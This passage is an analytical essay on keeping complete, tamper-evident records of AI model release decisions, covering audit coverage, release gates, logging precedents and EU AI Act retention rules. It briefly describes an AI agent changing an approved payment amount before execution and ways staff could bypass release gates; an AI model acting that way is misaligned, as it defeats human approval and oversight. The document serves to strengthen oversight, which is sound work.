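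| Change in the serving log | Matching decision record |
|---|---|
| 2 March: employees gain access | Record 1 |
| 12 May: preview users gain access | Record 4 |
| 15 June: the public gains access | Record 5 |
| 6 July: a new version replaces the old one | None |
| 9 July: the earlier version returns | Record 6 |

Four of the five changes in the serving log have records, so coverage is 80%. The other two records, the April refusal and the May waiver, match nothing in the log because neither changed what the servers did. They are excluded from the calculation because counting all six records would give an impossible 120%.

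Because of the same limitation, the auditor cannot use the serving log to find a missing refusal or waiver. If the developer had recorded neither the refusal nor the waiver, coverage would still be 80%, but the share of all seven decisions with a record would fall from 86% to 57%. The auditor needs other populations to find these omissions.

| Population | Missing decisions it could reveal | What it would not reveal |
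|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs, from the test platform | Refusals after failed tests; waivers of required tests | Decisions that involved no test |
| Review tickets, from the system where teams request a release or waiver | Refusals, waivers and abandoned proposals | Anything nobody formally requested |
| Access grants, from the system that manages user accounts | Staff use, previews and restrictions on particular customers | Refusals; updates that leave the list of users unchanged |

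An auditor can use evaluation runs to detect a waiver only by checking them against the rules. The model failed the harmful-request test on 16 April, and the preview opened on 12 May. If the rules required a pass and the platform has no record of one between those dates, either someone waived the test or the developer broke its own rule. The auditor then knows to ask for a waiver even if the log contains none.

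Suppose the ticket system holds five requests, which led to the staff approval, the refusal, the waiver, the preview and the general release. Three of these decisions also appear in the serving log, along with two others, so the two populations together contain seven different decisions. Six of the seven have records, so coverage is 86%. The auditor should also list the decisions without records, because coverage would be the same whether the missing record was for a routine fix or a public launch.

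How independent these populations are depends on whom the auditor suspects. The infrastructure team's log is good evidence against a careless or dishonest release panel, but the company's leadership could order both teams to change their records. An auditor who doubts the leadership needs copies held elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's records or customers' own logs of which version handled their requests. Dai and colleagues similarly retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and these matched their ledger byte for byte.

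### Decisions that are hard to count

#### A system-prompt edit

A system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation to instruct the model. Changing a single sentence of it can change how the model responds to dangerous requests. A narrow definition of "release decision" would not cover such an edit, because it changes neither the model's weights nor the list of users. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process.

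A better rule is that a "version" includes everything the developer held fixed when it tested the model. The April record identifies the weights and the safety filter by their hashes, and it should identify the system prompt the same way. Editing the prompt would then create a new version, and giving that version to users would be a release decision. To avoid meeting over every minor edit, the panel could approve a narrow class of edits in advance and have software log each one. The serving log must also contain the prompt's hash, or coverage could be 100% even if no prompt edits were recorded.

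#### A gradual rollout

Developers often release a version to a small share of users first. If the 15 June release had reached 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of users, the serving log would show eight changes instead of five. Coverage would be 50% if only the first step matched the June record, or 88% if all four did. In both cases, the July update would still be the only decision without a record.

The auditor should therefore count decisions rather than log entries, and agree with the developer on how to group them before calculating anything. If the June record set out the four steps in advance, they form one decision and coverage remains 80%. A step that departs from the plan is a new decision, and so is a halt. Halts are easy to miss because the serving log shows only that nothing further happened. B proposes making a record whenever a release enters a state that someone may later need to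 understand. A "paused at 10%" entry would make a named person responsible for the claim that the pause continues.

#### An automatic update

Suppose a panel approves a rule that lets software release any update that passes a fixed set of tests, and the software releases one in July without anyone choosing to release it that day. The records should count as covering that update only if the panel recorded its approval of the rule beforehand and the software logged the update with the rule's version and the test results.

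The software should also log the updates it rejects. B says that very few systems keep records of what they refused, and calls denials the records "most often needed and least often retained". He bases this on experience with a permissions system for AI agents, not on a survey. Still, logging an automatic rejection takes almost no extra work, and an auditor who sees nineteen rejections before a pass will be suspicious of that pass.

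#### A decision nobody formally took

Suppose the panel had approved the preview for 30 days, and on 11 June nobody renewed or closed it. Access would continue unchanged, so neither the serving log nor the ticket system would show anything. Strictly speaking, the records would be complete, because no decision would be missing.

To catch such cases, the rules can require a decision whenever an approval expires, a model already in use fails a test, or someone reports a serious incident. The developer must record an outcome each time, even if it is "no change". Under this rule, the silence of 11 June would count as a missing record. The rule would not catch a proposal that a product team quietly dropped after a discouraging remark from a director. B acknowledges the same limit in his scheme, which covers requests but not "systems that never ask".

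### Decisions taken in private messages

If the panel's chair had approved the July update by text message, the serving log would show the update but not who approved it. If the chair had rejected a release by text, the only record might be on two people's phones.

US financial regulators have dealt with this problem on a large scale. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees throughout the firm discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. Their supervisors did too, including those responsible for enforcing the rules. The firm kept none of these messages and often did not search personal devices when the SEC demanded documents.

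The CFTC (2021), which fined JPMorgan $75 million on top of the SEC's $125 million, discovered the practice through messages from a third party. Its staff had already ordered the firm to hand over certain communications during a trading investigation. The messages showed that JPMorgan's traders had been using private channels, and some of them fell within the order. The other side of the conversation had kept a copy, which served as an independent population. A private message between two colleagues at an AI developer might have no such outside copy.

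The SEC has since criticized the wider enforcement campaign that followed. It counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 for failures to keep such messages, and said the cases had identified no direct harm to investors (SEC, 2026). That criticism is compatible with its 2021 finding that JPMorgan's failures had hindered several investigations and permanently deprived SEC staff of some evidence. Missing records can obstruct an investigator even when no particular investor loses money, and release records exist largely for investigators.

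The record-keeping rules for brokers remain in force. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a record-keeping charge against the broker Arete Wealth Management. The judge found that the text messages concerned basic brokerage business, including approvals, and rejected the argument that a violation is excusable because it is common in the industry. However, the SEC is considering changes to brokers' record-keeping duties, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

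Critics reasonably object that the duty is too broad. As Choe and Patrone describe the objection, applying the same duty to every electronic message turns "every hallway conversation" into a record that a firm must keep. Two SEC commissioners wrote in 2024 that firms did not seem to have an achievable way to comply.

A rule for release decisions can be much narrower than a duty to preserve every chat. It can let staff discuss a model anywhere but require them to record any resulting decision the same day and attach the message that conveyed it. This would be easier to follow, although it still relies on someone to copy the decision into the log.

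### Complete data in drug manufacturing and clinical trials

US regulations require drug manufacturers' laboratory records to include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a product meets its specifications. The FDA's guidance on these rules, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), forbids companies from testing sample after sample until one passes, a practice it calls "testing into compliance".

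According to Astrix's *What the FDA’s New Guidance on Data Integrity Means for Pharmaceutical Companies*, manufacturers must keep all data that form part of a required record, and their quality staff must evaluate the data before releasing a batch. A company needs a documented justification to disregard a failed result. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the FDA also recommends that managers ask whether their controls ensure complete data and whether staff document activities as they perform them.

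In the April case, this approach would let the panel set aside the 9 April run, which a server fault interrupted, only if the reason was on record. An auditor should check that reason against the server's log. The run had produced 7 harmful answers in 640, or 1.09%, so it was already above the 1% limit when it stopped.

The drug rule is harder to apply to AI developers, who run large numbers of exploratory tests. If a decision record had to include every run, the important results would be difficult to find. Clinical trial registration is one way to decide beforehand which results count. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers who want to publish a trial's results to register it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The entry exists before anyone knows whether the treatment works, so there is a public record of the trial even if the results are disappointing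 and never published.

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured the problem that registration addresses, using the FDA's files as the independent population. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, 51 had been published, a coverage of 69%. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, but only 14 of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, and 11 of those 14 appeared in a form that suggested success. A developer has a similar incentive to omit records of refusals and failed tests, so an auditor should calculate coverage separately for approvals and refusals, and for passed and failed tests.

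An AI developer could register each decisive test with an outside party before running it, giving the test version, the number of prompts and the pass mark. The developer would have to report a result for every registered test and could not use unregistered runs to support an approval. Registration would not guarantee that developers reported their results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results under US law and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. They could calculate those figures because the trials were on a public register.

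A dishonest AI developer can also run a test in secret and register it only after seeing a good result. Few drug companies can do this, because a clinical trial involves patients, hospitals and ethics committees and is hard to hide. A developer can run 2,000 prompts on its own computers in an afternoon and register the test the next morning if the model passes. An auditor would therefore need to compare the register with the test platform's log and get some assurance that the developer had not run the test elsewhere.

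## Release systems that refuse to run without a record

The fictional developer could release its update of 6 July 2028 without a record because its servers would run any version an engineer loaded. A *release gate* is a technical control that a model version must pass before the servers can run it for users. If the gate requires proof of a recorded approval, a missing record blocks the release immediately, instead of going unnoticed until an auditor finds the gap in 2031.

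### From approval to launch

For the general release of 15 June, the gate could work in four steps:

1. The panel approves the release. The chair signs a record that names the permitted users and the hashes of the weights, safety filter and system prompt.
2. Software writes the record to write-once storage, waits for confirmation that it is on disk, and reads it back to check it.
3. The software sends the log's new length and hash to an outside party and waits for a signed receipt. If the outside party runs a transparency log, the software also waits for an inclusion proof.
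4. The servers hash the files they are about to load. They load them only if a current approval names the same hashes and users, and the receipt covers that approval.

If any step fails, the model does not load, which is called *fail-closed* behaviour. On 6 July the new version's hashes would not have matched any approval, so the public would have kept using the June version until someone approved the update.

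The gate should fail closed only when a decision would give people a new version or wider access. If a withdrawal also had to wait for a receipt, a broken log could keep a dangerous model online. The developer should therefore carry out withdrawals and restrictions immediately and record them straight afterwards.

### Testing the order under failure

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Animesh Shaw tested whether records survive when the systems around them break. The software, Oathpost, decides whether an AI agent may take an action such as issuing a refund. It writes each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers the agent only after the entry is on disk. If it cannot write the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision. Depending on a setting, the agent's software then either blocks the action or lets it run and notes the gap in the record.

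Shaw defined five properties that the records should have. Each has a close equivalent for releases.

| Property | In Shaw's system | For a release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recorded | Every decision that an agent received is in the chain exactly once, with the same outcome | Every approval that the servers rely on is in the log, with the same terms |
| Single record | No request has two decision records | No proposal has two approvals |
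| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that someone sent | Every approval answers a real proposal |
| Chain intact | The numbers have no gaps and the hashes match | The same |
| Fail mode honoured | A fail-closed action runs only after a recorded approval; other actions leave a decision record or a gap note | No version goes live without an approval or an explicit gap record |

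He tested Oathpost in 70 runs, five for each of 13 faults and five with no fault. In each run he sent it 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, 155,946 requests in all. The faults included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing its network connection, filling the storage, and killing Oathpost itself. Every request had its own identifier, and the sender kept a list of the answers it received. After each run, a separate program compared that list with the chain.

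Oathpost returned 125,112 decisions and refused 29,166 requests. The other 1,668 requests got no answer. Every returned decision was recorded exactly once, every record matched a request, and every chain passed verification.

Shaw also tested a weakened version of the system to see whether the checker could detect a loss. He set the database to confirm entries before writing them to disk, then killed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the sender had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification, because the lost entries were the newest. A release gate therefore has to wait until the entry is on disk, and the developer should test the gate by deliberately causing a loss.

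Shaw's results apply only to the faults he tested. He triggered most of them just five times each, on one laptop, and he wrote both the system and the checker. He did not test a power cut or a dishonest administrator. The weakened version showed that the checker could catch missing decisions, but not whether it could catch duplicate or invented ones.

Recording before acting has the same benefit for release decisions, because that benefit does not depend on what the record contains. The speed limit doesn't matter for release decisions because there are so few of them. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. At that rate, Oathpost would need about a tenth of a second for the six decisions that the fictional developer recorded in 2028.

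#### A recorded decision may never have taken effect

In Shaw's 70 runs, 287 requests got no answer although the chain held a decision for them, and one request was refused although the chain recorded an approval. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two-second deadline at which Oathpost's client software stops waiting. Under the fail-closed setting, the agent would not have acted on those late approvals, but the chain would still list them.

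A separate test of 17,810 calls included the client software. No fail-closed action ran without a recorded approval. But 65 actions under the other setting had both a decision from Oathpost and a gap note from the client, which had stopped waiting for the decision.

An approval dated 15 June does not prove that the public got the model that day, since the launch might have failed or the developer might have postponed it. When the servers open access, they should add an entry to the record that cites the approval. Each approval should also expire if unused by a set date, so that an engineer cannot use a forgotten approval to launch an old version months later.

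### Confirmed storage and held actions

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why no software design can avoid waiting for storage. If a system answers before the record is on disk, a crash can erase the record of an answer that someone has already acted on. Beshane's prototype gives each caller a signed receipt that states whether the record had reached the disk.

In a benchmark with four parallel workers, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it left records in memory and about 242 when it waited for each record to be written to disk. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That might be too slow for some agent systems, but a release panel would not notice it, so a release gate should accept only receipts for records that are on disk.

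Beshane's prototype stops completely if a write fails, because carrying on with the next number would leave a gap in the log. Stopping is acceptable for a release log too. Anyone who keeps a receipt can later demand the matching record. Beshane measured speed and recovery time but, unlike Shaw, did not deliberately break the surrounding systems.

Both designs rely on the agent's software to obey the answer. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) offers a stricter option, which places a program between an agent and its payment tool. The program holds each payment until the decision is on disk, and never contacts the tool after a refusal. Janus also has a looser mode, in which the agent's own software makes the payment and could ignore a refusal. A release gate should follow the stricter design, because servers that cannot load an unapproved model are a much stronger safeguard than a deployment script that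 engineers are supposed to run first.

Arslan killed Janus's coordinating process 144 times in one set of tests and 81 times in another. Each interrupted task resumed and reached the same outcome as it would have without the crash. In a 72-hour test, he killed and restarted the log writer 81,033 times without damaging the log. But when he killed the main copy of the log during writing and switched to a second copy, one of 40 confirmed writes was missing. A developer that keeps two copies of its release log should therefore wait for both to confirm a record before it opens access.

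Arslan also found a flaw in Janus that matters for releases. A person could approve a payment of 100, the agent could change the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and Janus would apply the approval to the larger payment because it tied approvals to the attempt rather than the amount. Each record was valid on its own, so Janus's audit tool accepted the log. The first repair left five other routes to similar substitutions.

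If a release record approves only "the June model", someone could replace the safety filter after the vote. Including each file's hash in the approval prevents this, but only if the servers compute the hashes from the files they load. If they rely on a label that an engineer supplies, the engineer can put the approved label on a different file.

### Gates for model files and updates

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks model files before an organisation trains, adapts or deploys them. Each signed statement about a file's origin, security scans or tests refers to the file by its hash, so nobody can attach the statement to another file with the same name. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks each file, and always writes a record.

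In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it. Tan and colleagues have published a plan for testing the gate but no results. They focus mainly on tampered components, not on whether a model is too dangerous to release. Quarantine would still suit release decisions, because the developer could hold a version with missing paperwork without recording that the panel had refused it.

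In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) tested a gate on software updates in a simulation without language models. The simulated software screens people for a lender and flags those who meet certain criteria. When the screening rule changes, a search program proposes edits to the software. The gate tests each edit on past cases labelled under the new rule. To pass, an edit must clearly reduce the error it targets and make no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong. The gate records every verdict, including rejections, in a hash chain before any edit goes live.

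Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits. One rejected edit would have stopped the software from treating an official designation as grounds for a flag. It would have removed 287 false alarms and added four, but it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong by clearing people whom the software should have flagged. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check that considered only visible errors, the system admitted 550 edits, and 309 of them made the software worse.

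The gate also rejected the exactly correct edit 25 times. In the hardest condition, the software recovered in only five of ten runs. When the tolerance was doubled to 1%, it recovered in all ten, and the gate admitted no harmful edits. An auditor who saw only the 144 admissions could not have known that the threshold was too strict.

These rates have little relevance to a release panel, which weighs evidence that no formula covers. They are more relevant to automatic model updates, where software applies a fixed test.

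### Browsers that reject unlogged certificates

Web browsers already enforce logging on a large scale. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms the site's identity. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate from a publicly trusted authority to come with signed timestamps from at least two public logs, or three if the timestamps are inside the certificate and it is valid for more than 180 days. The timestamps must come from at least two different log operators.

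Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning if a certificate lacks this evidence of logging, according to *Certificate Transparency* from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser. The policy allows authorities to issue unlogged certificates, but these do not work in Chrome, so any authority that wants to sell certificates has a strong reason to log them.

Google introduced the rule in stages, applying it to certificates from Symantec in June 2016 and to all new certificates from 30 April 2018 (Google, *Certificate Transparency*). Issuers now have duties too. DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, cited another Chrome policy when it announced that it would log every public certificate from 1 June 2026, including those it issues only for testing. A developer could introduce a release gate in similar stages, starting with public releases and adding staff use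 once the system works reliably.

A certificate timestamp is only the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time. If the operator breaks the promise, outsiders find out later, if at all. Websites often need certificates quickly, but a model release can wait a few hours, so a release gate can require proof that the release record is already in the log.

Chrome stops enforcing the browser check after 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, partly so that an outdated list cannot block certificates from newer logs indefinitely. Some other programs check certificates against frozen lists. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* warns that these programs get no protection, because the lists include two imitation logs whose secret keys are public. Anyone can use those keys to make an unlogged certificate pass. A release gate would also give no protection if it accepted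 receipts signed with a key that the developer's own engineers could use.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies a similar rule to the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which run AI models when a request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server must use hardware-protected keys to prove which software it is running. The user's device checks the software's hashes against a public append-only log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

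Apple also publishes the software itself, within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. Outside researchers can then check that the published files match the log. The log does not show why Apple approved a version, who objected, or which tests it failed. An AI developer could link each log entry to the decision record by including the record's hash. The public would see only the hash, and a regulator could demand the full record.

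Apple's devices need assurance that the servers are genuine, which depends partly on how Apple builds, inspects and registers them, and not only on cryptography. Apple (2026) hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its claims about the controls over this registration system for the year to April 2026.

Both precedents put the check on the user's side, where the server's operator cannot simply switch it off. Apple controls the devices' software as well as the servers, though, so its users still have to trust that an update will not quietly remove the check. The fictional developer would run its release gate on its own servers, so its leadership could order engineers to remove it. A cloud provider hosting another company's model, or a business customer connecting through its own software, could run the check independently. Someone using a chatbot in an ordinary browser has no equivalent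 check today.

### Ways round the gate

A release system can only block actions that go through it. Shaw assumes that every action reaches Oathpost, but if an agent had another route to its tools, Oathpost would not record what it did through that route. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer could bypass the release system by copying the weights to a test cluster and giving outsiders access to the cluster.

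*Arya Forge* (Bhatnagar and Marla, 2026) describes a real system with a second release route. The system releases financial training data, and its normal route requires an approval tied to the exact contents of the dataset. The code also contains a lower-level tool that writes releases without the full approval check. The paper treats this tool as trusted, so anyone who can run it must be trusted too.

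The developer can close many such routes by encrypting the stored weights and giving the decryption key only to servers that run the gate. It should also treat every change to the gate's code or rules as a release decision with its own record. Otherwise someone could switch off the check for ten minutes, launch a model and switch it back on. These measures reduce the number of people who can bypass the gate, but executives with enough authority could still do it. The comparison with independent serving logs is therefore still necessary, and any version that reached users without passing the gate deserves particular attention.

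### Emergencies and outages

A gate need not delay a simple rollback, though engineers may reasonably fear that it will delay an urgent repair. When the developer reversed the July update, the 15 June approval already named the earlier version, so the servers could load it immediately and record the rollback afterwards.

An urgent repair that nobody has approved is a harder case. Suppose the June version had the same fault as the July update, so a rollback would not have helped, and the outside log was also unavailable. The developer could take the model offline, but hospitals or other customers might depend on it. An emergency procedure could let two managers open the gate after they sign a *gap record*, which lists what was missing when access opened.

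| Field | Example of a gap record |
|---|---|
| Version | June weights with new safety filter C, both identified by hash |
| Reason | The current filter lets through instructions for a serious crime |
| Missing | Panel approval; receipt from the outside log |
| Authorised by | The duty managers for safety and infrastructure, with signatures |
| Access opened | 9 July 2028, 02:40 UTC |
| Expiry | 10 July 2028, 02:40 UTC; access closes unless the panel has approved filter C |
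| Review | By the panel within 24 hours, and by the board's safety committee within a week |

At expiry, the servers should close access, because returning automatically to the last approved version would bring back the fault.

Shaw's experiments include a simple form of gap record. When Oathpost was unavailable, actions under the more permissive setting could still run, but only after the client software had written a note to its own disk. In the runs where he killed the database, 62 actions ran this way, and all of them had notes. He did not test what happens if the client also crashes. The permissive setting is Oathpost's default, so actions can run during an outage unless the customer changes it, whereas a release gate should block them by default.

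Anyone who wants to avoid the panel could cause an outage to trigger the exception. The two managers should therefore come from different teams, and they should send the gap record to the regulator or auditor the same day by another route, such as email. A single gap record in two years may suggest a sensible system, but one before every major launch means the emergency procedure has become routine.

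Apple made the opposite choice for Private Cloud Compute. Its servers have no remote access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even to fix an outage. Staff therefore have no exception they could abuse, but engineers also lose tools they normally use for repairs. An AI developer that allowed no exceptions might sometimes have to shut a model down because it could not record the repair.

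Most log outages need no exception. Certificates usually contain their timestamps, so a browser does not have to contact the logs during each connection. The developer can likewise store the receipt with the model, so that servers can restart an approved version while the log is offline and only new releases would have to wait. In Shaw's tests, normal service usually returned about a second after he repaired a fault, and at worst after five seconds.

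The developer can also shorten the wait by using three outside logs and accepting receipts from any two. Browser makers also set standards for log availability. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) requires operators of certificate logs to keep them reliably available and allows Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to disqualify a log.

### Approval as a formality

When a release gate requires an approval, people may start giving approvals as a formality. The chair could sign whatever arrives so that the launch can proceed, and the servers would accept the signature. Arya Forge does not verify the approver's identity and relies on the organisation to ensure that the approval is genuine. A release gate should at least check the chair's signature, although this cannot show whether the chair read the evidence.

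In an early version of Janus, Arslan found that the two programs meant to check payments approved every one, because Janus sent them each request without the amount or any other facts. Human approvers can be in the same position if the release system shows them only a button and a model name. It should show them the test counts, the failed runs and any dissent, and require them to sign a text that includes those facts.

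The gate can also check some of the record's contents. Under the fictional developer's policy, software could recompute the upper confidence limit and refuse an approval if the limit was above 1% and no waiver was recorded. Such checks depend on accurate inputs. In one of Arslan's tests, with a stand-in that approved every loan, Janus blocked all 20 loans whose declared amount exceeded the lender's limit but paid four whose declared amount did not match the application. A release gate would likewise accept a false count of harmful answers unless it read the count directly from the test platform.

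Checks can also be too strict. In 19 test releases, Arya Forge blocked all 11 that Bhatnagar and Marla had designed to fail, but it also rejected four that expressed valid content in another form. If a release gate often blocks good releases over wording, staff will ask for exemptions and managers will start granting them routinely.

Later review by people who did not take part in the decision is the best defence against empty approvals. They could pick a few approvals each quarter, read the evidence and decide whether they would have signed. They can start with the log. If it records that the chair received a 200-page test report at 14:00 and signed the approval at 14:02, the reviewers should ask what the chair had read.

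## Which laws require the records to be kept, and for how long

None of the main AI laws in the EU, California or New York requires developers to keep release decisions in write-once storage or to anchor them cryptographically. These laws do require developers to keep or publish documents related to the decision, such as test results, a justification for the release or a safety framework. The retention periods range from six months to ten years and start from different events, so a developer must work out which rule covers each document before setting a storage lock.

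### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on *providers* of *high-risk* AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one for medical devices. A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system by itself, so the fictional developer would have these duties only if it also supplied a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool built on its model.

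#### Ten years for documentation

Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents available to national authorities until ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The full list, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* (part of the non-profit's online edition of the Act), includes the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, and the EU declaration of conformity, which is the provider's formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a notified body (an outside assessor) took part, the provider must also keep that body's decisions and the documentation of any changes it approved.

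The article does not require a form that nobody can alter. Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before release and then keep it up to date (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). An auditor in 2031 will want the text as it stood on 15 June 2028, but that text will be gone if the provider has overwritten the file. The provider should therefore save and lock each version separately.

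Article 18 also leaves each member state to decide how the documents stay available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or closes. A storage lock offers little protection in that case because it lasts only as long as the company's cloud account, but a copy held by an outside custodian would still be available.

#### Start dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the ten-year period or the six-month period for logs. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of an Annex III use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I.

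The fictional general release of 15 June 2028 falls between these dates. If the developer launched a recruitment tool that day, Article 18 would apply immediately. If it launched an AI component of a medical device, the high-risk duties would apply only if the developer significantly changed the design on or after 2 August 2028. If the developer supplies one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

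A provider that relies on this exemption will need evidence of the launch date and the original design. An anchored approval that includes the hashes of the released files would help prove the design, but not the launch date.

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 18 and 19, for product-linked systems where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Until then, a company that makes AI for medical devices cannot be sure that the ten-year duty will apply to it in full.

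#### Six months for operating logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Logs from systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

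Such a log could show that a system matched a face at 14:05 on 20 June 2028, but not why a panel had approved that version five days earlier, who had dissented or which tests it had failed. Software creates the log entries while the system runs, but people make the release decision before the public can use the system. If they refuse the release, there may be no log entries at all.

Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers and deployers must each keep only the logs under their own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Neither article says when the six months start. The natural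 reading is that they run from the date of each entry.

This short period makes it harder to check whether decision records are complete. If the system's log included the version in use, it could reveal the unrecorded update of 6 July 2028, but the provider could delete that entry on 6 January 2029. An auditor who arrived in 2031 would still find the documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years, but might have no independent log to compare it with. The infrastructure team could solve this by copying each version change, without user data, to a separate list kept as long as the decision records.

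#### Where the release decision belongs

Release decisions fit better under the Act's rules on quality management and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a quality management system with procedures for handling modifications, for testing before, during and after development, and for record-keeping. The system must also set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. In the fictional case, it would include release policy 2.1, which sets the 1% limit, and the rule that a panel must approve each release.

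The technical documentation covers the evidence. The European Commission's *Recital 71* lists a system's capabilities and limitations, its training and testing, and its risk management among the contents. Annex IV of the Act is more specific and requires test logs, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and a description of relevant changes over the system's life. The documentation should therefore include the failed April runs if they were part of testing the system that the developer later released.

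It is less clear whether Article 18 covers the record of a particular decision, such as the April refusal with its dissent. The provider must keep documentation "concerning" the quality management system, which could include records showing that people followed the procedures. A procedure for approving releases would be hard to check without a record of an approval. But Article 17 describes the system's documentation as written policies, procedures and instructions, and a record of one decision is none of these. A cautious provider would keep the record for ten years anyway, since storing it costs little.

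If the refusal were final and the system were never released, the ten-year period would never start, so the Act gives the least protection to records of decisions that kept a system off the market.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers training, testing and evaluation results. Providers must supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets no retention period.

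Article 54 of the AI Act does set an explicit retention period for providers outside the EU. They must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's version of the text. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The Act therefore sets an explicit ten-year period for an American developer's documentation but not for a French developer's. An authority could also use the representative's copy to check whether the developer had changed its own, though the representative can keep only what the developer hands over.

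Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. The Code is voluntary and binds only the companies that sign it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency chapter requires signatories to keep model documentation for at least ten years after a model's first release and to protect it from unauthorised modification. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring integrity, but it is weaker than write-once storage because a company could argue that a change was authorised if an executive with authority over the files ordered it.

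#### The justification for a release

The Code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most advanced models on the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The people who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

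Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision. These requirements cover much of what a decision record should contain, but the report need not include the vote or any dissent.

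The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but an interim version with the reasons for proceeding must arrive without delay. If the AI Office receives and keeps its own copy, it can detect later changes to those reasons by comparing texts, without a cryptographic anchor. This safeguard is weaker if the signatory only provides a link to a file it still controls.

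Under the same chapter, if a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the original justification, the signatory must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the fictional update of 6 July 2028 was such a change, releasing it without a new assessment and an updated report would have broken the commitment, whether or not the developer kept a decision log.

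The chapter covers refusals less well. It requires signatories to hold back or withdraw a model when its risks are unacceptable, but the report is due only when a model is going on the market, so the April refusal would not require one. The failed April tests should appear in the June report, which must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks.

#### What signatories must keep

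The safety chapter requires signatories to keep some records for at least ten years after a model goes on the market: detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures. A separate paragraph requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, but sets no period. The Future of Life Institute's overview applies the ten-year period to detailed records of safety and risk management in general, which is broader than the chapter's wording.

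The April refusal and the May waiver would both count as key decisions. But signatories don't have to collect this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A developer could comply by keeping scattered emails and writing its summary of the reasons years later, when it knows how the decision turned out.

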